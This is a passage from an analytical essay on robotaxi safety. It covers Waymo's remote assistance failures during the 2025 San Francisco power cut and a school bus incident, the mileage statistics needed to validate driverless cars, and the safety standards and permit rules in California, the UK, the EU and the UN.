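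Koopman's comparison with level 2 is weak, because a level 2 driver watches the road continuously and can take over at once. Koopman's argument about the driving task is stronger, because that task includes responding to objects and events, and a car cannot respond properly to a traffic light until a system or a person has read it.

An automated driving system (ADS) can reject a remote assistant's advice, but this protects the car better against some mistakes than others. The ADS can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its own sensors detect the cyclist. If it requests help because it cannot tell whether a light is red, it has little to check the answer against.

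Waymo says a 2025 audit by TÜV Süd confirmed that its practices follow the industry's guidance on remote assistance. The audit examined training, daily operations, and whether the work met the definition of remote assistance. Koopman asks whether the car and the agent are acceptably safe together. To answer that, a company would need to measure how often agents give wrong answers and what the cars then do.

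### When many cars ask at once

Suppose 1,000 cars send a request at the same moment, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. Seventy agents would need

1,000 × 30 / 70 ≈ 429 seconds,

or about 7 minutes, to answer them all. The last cars would spend nearly all of that time waiting, possibly in the middle of a junction.

During a longer disruption, cars request help repeatedly. In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars on the road, each car normally makes one 30-second request an hour, which keeps about seven agents busy on average. Suppose a power cut then disables the traffic lights, and each car needs help again after every two minutes of driving. If agents always answered immediately, each car would need an agent for 30 seconds out of every two and a half minutes, so the fleet would need 160 agents.

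With only 70 agents, the service can handle 140 requests a minute, so each car gets help once every 5.7 minutes. The car drives for two of those minutes and stands still for the other 3.7.

A company can therefore have ten times the remote staff it needs on an ordinary day and still have too few in a power cut. Hiring enough people for the worst day would leave most of them idle the rest of the year. It is cheaper to make the cars need help less often, or to take them off the road before requests start to queue.

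### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power after a substation fire. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and the delays added to congestion.

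At a regulatory conference in January, Waymo's representative would not say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, a timeline and some totals:

- *Noon.* The first traffic lights went dark. For several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them.
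- *About 5 pm.* Requests rose far above normal, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for answers.
- *About 5:55 pm.* Waymo suspended its service and sped up efforts to park its cars or bring them back to the depot.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

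*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences for other people. One stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, because refusing new passengers does not clear cars already in the road.

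The surge in requests does not explain every problem. At 2:20 pm, more than two and a half hours before the surge, firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car out of the way. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders moved its cars, while the city documented at least four and believes it missed others. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times.

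Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. That seems mostly right, as the cars could usually cross a dark junction. But Waymo had also designed them to request confirmation, under a protocol from its early deployment, and had not adapted it to a much larger fleet. Smith points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others. An agent who deals with each car separately may answer one that is still blocked by another.

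Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This shortens the queue but removes a human check, so it is safe only if the cars handle dark junctions well without one.

San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans scaled to each fleet's size and exercises with local agencies to test those plans. Waymo told the regulator that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues for the current rulemaking to address. The ambulance delay alone makes that claim hard to accept. Missy Cummings of George Mason University also thinks remote assistance needs regulation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

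### A wrong answer about a school bus

In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo traced this to a software release, widely deployed in mid-September, that changed how the ADS predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, the ADS sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to make room. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

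On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus too, and there was no crash. These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

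Until the agent's answer, the ADS had done well: it had stopped, flagged its uncertainty and sent the right question. Markey's office fairly uses the incident to challenge the companies' assurance that an ADS will ignore dangerous advice. The office also asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence, which seems unlikely for an agent in Michigan, or saw outdated images. A delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have mattered, because the bus was standing still with its signals on.

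Some invented numbers show how a car could guard against such a mistake. Suppose the ADS is 90% sure that the bus's signals are on, and agents answer this kind of question wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is still

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%.

That is far too high for driving past children when waiting would take perhaps a minute. If a second agent independently gave the same answer, the chance would fall to about 0.4%, but two agents looking at the same poor image may make the same mistake.

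The NTSB is also examining a case from 25 March, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports. In November NHTSA began to review whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents the agency knew of happened after Waymo had finished the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation.

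### Leaving a minimal risk condition

Under European Union rules, a fully automated vehicle that has stopped in a minimal risk condition may move again only after its self-checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed procedure for this in the regulations and standards they examined. They list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, including power failures, flash ice and passengers who interfere with the driving. After a stop, the remote operator can leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or let it drive with reduced capability to a better place.

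Whether the remote operator should move a stopped car depends on where it is and why it stopped. A car that has stopped in a motorway lane because of a fault is in danger, so the operator should check whether it can still drive slowly to the shoulder. But the connection may drop on the way, or the fault may make the car swerve into the next lane. Other drivers may also have assumed that the car would stay where it was.

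A car that pulled onto the shoulder in heavy rain poses a different problem, because it works normally once the rain ends but has to rejoin fast traffic from a standstill. At 2 metres per second squared, it needs 14.5 seconds and 210 metres to reach 65 miles per hour. A car already travelling at that speed covers 420 metres in the same time. Unless the stopped car can build up speed on the shoulder, it needs a gap of more than 210 metres behind it, so the operator may reasonably decide to leave it there.

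Kröger and Brettin analysed five of the causes they listed by drawing trees of yes-or-no questions, in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. The trees help to identify decisions, but they contain no probabilities, so they cannot show which option is safest. Unlike a safety driver, who can get out and look, the operator depends mainly on data from the stopped car, whose sensors or software may be the reason it stopped. Kröger and Brettin identify this dependence as a problem.

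Remote staff have handled at least one restart after a car hit a person. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, braked but hit a child, then stopped in its lane. The child walked to the kerb with minor injuries. An agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. Waymo told Markey that its ADS is designed to pull over after it detects a collision, whether or not an agent has confirmed the collision. The Cruise car also began to pull over after its collision, while a woman was underneath it.

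Sometimes staying put and moving are both unacceptably dangerous. Kröger and Brettin suggest keeping cars out of places where this could happen, even if the ADS can drive there. For a robotaxi, that might rule out a long tunnel without a shoulder.

When remote staff cannot get a car moving, the company needs people close enough to reach it within minutes. At 5:28 pm during the San Francisco power cut, city staff first asked Waymo to move the car that was blocking the ambulance. They called again at 5:55 pm to ask when a field team would arrive.

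## Deciding when the safety driver can be removed

Before a developer removes the safety driver, it needs to know what the ADS does when nobody corrects it. A takeover hides this.

Leaving takeovers out of the count makes the ADS look better than it is, because drivers tend to take over where it is most likely to fail. Suppose test cars encounter 1,000 lane closures. The driver takes over at 50 of them, and the ADS handles the other 950 correctly. Its failure rate is zero if the takeovers are left out. But if the ADS would have entered the closed lane at 10 of those 50, its actual failure rate is 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

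### Replaying the event without the takeover

Schwall and colleagues' 2020 study of Waymo's takeovers used counterfactual simulation to estimate what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. In four cases, a Waymo car was slowing for a right turn with its signal on when another car tried to pass it on the right, and the operator took over. In the simulations, the Waymo car made its turn and the two cars touched, even after the researchers allowed for the other driver's likely reaction. They estimated the severity of such contacts from what the car hit and the speed and angle of the impact.

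The researchers used the software version that was in the car at the time. A newer version would probably have done better, but engineers had already used these takeovers to improve it, so the result would have overstated the software's ability.

Of the study's 47 actual and simulated contacts, 30 would probably have caused no injuries. The other 17 could have caused minor injuries, and eight of those were severe enough to set off an airbag.

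Such estimates are weakest when people behave unusually. In one event, a driver came the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car braked to a stop. The researchers assumed the other driver was too impaired or tired to react, so the simulation ended in a head-on crash at 29 miles per hour. A driver who noticed the stopped car might have swerved.

The model can also undercount collisions, because it assumes each driver would respond to a given situation in only one way. Suppose 2,000 takeovers lead to simulated near misses in which an attentive driver would avoid contact. If 1% of real drivers were looking at their phones at that moment, about 20 of these would be collisions, and the simulation would count none. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that the errors can go in either direction, and suggest giving each event a probability of collision.

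A replay also becomes less reliable the longer it runs. Once the simulated car leaves the path the real car took, the recorded images no longer show what the simulated car's cameras would see. A replay of a few seconds is enough to test a right turn, but a car in a closed lane may spend a minute among road workers, and the simulator would have to generate everything the workers do.

### How many miles are enough?

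Miles without a driver avoid the problem of takeovers, but a developer needs a great many of them. If an event has a true rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* reaches 3. After *n* miles with no event, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below

3 / *n*.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, applied nearly the same formula to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Matching that rate takes

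3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

Fleets have grown since then. On the same assumptions, the 4,488 cars that Waymo recalled in November 2026 would need about 100 days to drive these miles. Real robotaxis would take longer because they spend much of their time parked or charging. But a fleet drives these miles after the company has removed the safety driver, so the company can't use them to decide whether to remove the driver in the first place.

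Every death raises the requirement:

| Deaths observed | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to match 1.09 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / *n* | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 / *n* | 435 million |
| 3 | 7.8 / *n* | 711 million |
| 10 | 17.0 / *n* | 1.56 billion |

These bounds use the Poisson distribution, which suits small counts. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises well-known estimates of billions of miles, including RAND's, because they rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The criticism doesn't affect the 275 million figure. It also matters little for Kalra and Paddock's estimate that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths.

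Less serious harm is easier to measure. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a driverless system matches that rate. But this wouldn't establish its death rate, because a record of minor crashes would not predict a cluster of severe ones. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn that one defective update could cause such a cluster before the company withdraws it.

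### Rare situations and new software

The formula assumes that future driving will resemble the test driving. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two systems that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The first has only 100 kinds of surprise, so a billion test miles reveal each kind about ten times, and engineers can fix them all. The second has a heavy tail of 100,000 kinds. The same testing reveals only 1% of them, so fixing those barely lowers the rate of dangerous surprises.

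Before the fixes, both systems would show about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, so engineers cannot tell them apart by the rate alone. They also need to look at how often the same kinds of surprises recur. If nearly every recent surprise is of a kind they have seen before, they may have few kinds left to find, but if nearly every one is new, they have yet to find most of them.

Miles driven by an old version of the software are evidence about a new version only where the behaviour has stayed the same. One update, for example, led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses. If a fleet drives 3 million miles a week and gets new driving software every four weeks, each version covers 12 million miles, less than 5% of the 275 million.

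After each update, the developer has to justify which earlier evidence still applies. Discarding all of it every time would be too strict, since a change to the door locks does not affect braking.

### ISO 21448 and unknown hazards

A car can be dangerous even when every part works as its designers intended. ISO 21448, the standard for this kind of hazard, defines the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from such hazards (ISO, 2022). It covers automation levels 1 to 5 and remote assistance that could lead to a hazard.

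ISO 21448 divides the cause of a hazard into two parts. A *functional insufficiency* is a gap in the specification or a limit on what the system can do, and a *triggering condition* is the circumstance that exposes it. In the Tempe crash, the functional insufficiency was a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The triggering condition was Elaine Herzberg doing so, which created a hazard without requiring any component to fail.

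The standard sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | The ADS behaves safely | The ADS behaves dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developer | A standard lane closure that the car has passed in many tests | Deep water that the car slows for but enters |
| Unknown to the developer | A strange load on a lorry that the car would handle well | A pattern of cones that nobody has tried and the car would drive through |

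For known dangerous scenarios, engineers change the design or restrict the ODD, then test again until the car behaves safely. They also have to search for unknown dangerous scenarios, which can involve long road tests, varied simulations and staged scenes. Once they find one, it becomes known and they can work on it.

Nobody can measure the unknown dangerous area directly, so ISO has the developer set an acceptance criterion, such as no more than one accident in a given distance. The developer also sets a validation target that would show the car meets the criterion, such as a long run without dangerous behaviour. Choosing that target means using the mileage formula again, with the same weaknesses. A supervised run also depends on the driver to notice dangerous behaviour that causes no crash, so the car may encounter some unknown scenarios without anyone recognising them.

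### What a safety case must cover without a driver

UL 4600 is an American standard for judging autonomous vehicles, and Koopman led the work on its first draft. It gives developers a long list of topics that the safety case must address, including work that a driver does without being told to, such as noticing a flat tyre or talking to the police after a crash. Developers must also choose indicators to monitor in service so that they find out if one of their claims is false. The standard doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe a particular design.

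ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance for automated driving at levels 3 and 4. Its scope, as published by the British standards body BSI, covers design, testing and the period after release. It exempts systems that were already in use or development when it came out. It also does not cover safety during development, so it is a guide to driverless operation and offers little help with deciding whether a safety driver protects the public before then.

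Suppose a company wants to remove the driver from one four-mile robotaxi route between a railway station and a hospital, where no road has a speed limit above 35 miles per hour. Its main claim is that the cars are acceptably safe on this route with nobody in the driving seat. Under that, it might make these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| *Detection:* the ADS notices closed lanes, officers' signals and deep water in time to stop | Staged scenes in which the safety driver waits as long as is safe, and replays of takeovers | The ADS enters a staged closure, or a driver takes over for a hazard it had not registered |
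| *Response:* after any single fault, the car can reach a place where it does not block an ambulance | Engineers disable brakes, cameras and computers on a copy of each stretch of the route | A stretch with no such place within reach, or one fault that disables both driving channels |
| *Remote help:* an agent answers within 30 seconds, and one wrong answer cannot send the car into danger | A drill in which every car asks at once, and tests with deliberately wrong answers | A long queue in the drill, or a car that passes a school bus because an agent said its signals were off |
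| *Monitoring:* the company learns of each failure and can stop the fleet before it happens again | Drills for withdrawing the cars, and checks that the logs capture staged errors | The company first hears of an error from the police, or a second car repeats it |

The remote help claim is only useful if the detection claim holds.

The mileage formula also applies to staged scenes. If the fleet will pass 2,000 closures a year, 300 staged closures without a miss would show that the fleet misses fewer than 1 in 100. That could still mean up to 20 incursions a year. It would take 6,000 staged closures without a miss to show that the fleet would average less than one incursion a year.

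The company would need fewer trials if it made a narrower claim. If the city announces nine out of ten closures and the cars avoid those, they will encounter only 200 a year, and 600 successful trials would be enough. The trials would have to focus on unannounced closures, which may well be harder, with fewer signs and improvised layouts.

The company should write down the last column before testing starts and decide who will put the drivers back if any event listed there happens. Otherwise the company will be very tempted to call each failure an exception and send out a patch while the cars keep running.

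### Permit rules in California

The rules California adopted on 28 April 2026 set out three stages for a company: testing with a driver, driverless testing and commercial deployment. A light vehicle has to complete 50,000 miles with a driver and then another 50,000 without one. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the company must also submit a safety case for the hardware, the software and its operations.

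By the 3/*n* formula, 50,000 miles without a crash show only that the car crashes less than once every 17,000 miles. Human drivers have one reported crash about every 526,000 miles, according to Kalra and Paddock's figures. The mileage requirement is therefore useful only for screening out bad systems, and the decision rests mainly on the safety case.

*California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, reports that the safety case must address at least 14 areas. The DMV will examine its substance and may bring in outside experts. That is a big change from the federal self-assessments, which are voluntary and tend to be general descriptions of the product. Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must also find that the company's testing shows no "unreasonable risk". The DMV has a great deal of discretion because the rules do not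 define that term, and ISO's definition, which refers to what is unacceptable under "valid societal moral concepts", is no more precise.

In California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the testing rules, fallback follows a system failure or an exit from the ODD, as it does for SAE International. ISO also includes the detection of a functional insufficiency or of potentially hazardous behaviour. If a car detects that it is driving among cones, inside its ODD and with nothing broken, it clearly needs a fallback under ISO's definition, but whether it needs one under California's draft is open to argument.

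An official instruction can also take a vehicle out of its ODD. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) discusses heavy lorries that the authorities divert from a freeway onto an alternate route. If a lorry can't drive that route by itself, it may have to enter a minimal risk condition. The police would then have a stopped lorry as well as the original emergency.

Several new duties apply after release. Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of officials closing it off. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* dates the emergency-response provisions to 1 July 2026. Other parts of the rules are taking effect in stages.

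The DMV can now limit a fleet's size and speed, or where and in what weather it operates, without withdrawing its permit. Its draft defines an "imminent hazard" as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue while the DMV investigates, so the DMV does not have to wait for a crash. The DMV used that term for the freeway restriction on Waymo in November. This flexibility is valuable because the DMV can act early on a specific weakness, when it might hesitate to shut down an entire service.

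Data are still a weak point. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a recorder that stores sensor data for the 30 seconds before a collision. A car that drives past a road crew without hitting anyone would not trigger it, so investigators would depend on whatever other data the company chose to keep.

### Permit rules in the UK, the EU and the UN

Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but the government did not plan to have the full system working until the second half of 2027. The Act requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. If nobody on board is responsible for the driving, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle. Koopman and Widen note that the Law Commission, whose 2022 report preceded the Act, also recommended against shifting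 risk onto vulnerable groups.

The EU has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. Under these rules, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, while California issues permits to companies for particular operations. The EU's rules on fallback cover both reaching a minimal risk condition and leaving it.

The UN's new global rules also use type approval, with a separate version for countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Like California, they require a safety case. The rules take effect only in countries that apply them, and the United States does not use UN type approval, so they do not replace California's permits.

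### Average risk or added constraints

Developers usually argue from average risk. A fleet that drives a billion miles a year at half the death rate of human drivers would prevent about five deaths a year. On this view, a regulator that waits for a nearly perfect system is letting people die. Koopman and Widen cite work by Kalra and Groves that supports deployment once automated vehicles are just 10% safer than human drivers.

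The argument depends on a death rate that nobody has established yet. Koopman writes in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that no company has driven enough to support a statistically credible conclusion about deaths. Comparing death rates with those of human drivers can also credit the software for safety that comes from the vehicle. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet that has 10% fewer deaths than human drivers, entirely because its cars are new and have automatic emergency braking. In that example, a person driving the same car would do better than the ADS.

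Koopman's main objection is that even an excellent average safety record would not be enough to make a fleet acceptable. He imagines that automation cuts US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every remaining victim is a child in a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Few people would accept that, even with fewer deaths overall. He therefore treats the average as one of several constraints, and doing well on one could not make up for failing another. An acceptable fleet would also have to drive defensively, obey road rules unless it has a good reason not to, have no unresolved defects that would justify a recall, and avoid increasing the risk to any identifiable group.

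Constraints can also lead to deaths. If a fleet saves six people a year but kills one road worker who would have survived among human drivers, withdrawing the whole fleet to protect the worker would leave five more people dead. But the worker's risk is concentrated at lane closures, so keeping the cars off roads with closures would protect the worker and preserve most of the benefit. This is the best argument for targeted restrictions, and it makes the two positions much easier to reconcile than they first seem. Reconciling them is hard when the danger is spread over the whole service and no restriction can remove it while keeping the benefit.

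Developers have some evidence about safety for particular groups of road users. In one comparison, Waymo reports 5 injury crashes with pedestrians, where its benchmark for human drivers would predict 66, and 7 with cyclists, where it would predict 46. These are the company's own figures, but reductions that large are evidence against the idea that its cars protect passengers at the expense of people outside. The comparison has no separate category for road workers or emergency crews.

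Koopman also wants automated vehicles not to make transport as a whole less safe, for example by drawing passengers from buses, which are safer per passenger-mile than cars. A reader of his post objects that some of the extra trips would give people mobility they did not have before, and that this is worth some risk. Testing on the station route could not settle this disagreement, so it seems better left to the authorities that decide how many robotaxis a city should have than addressed in a company's safety case.
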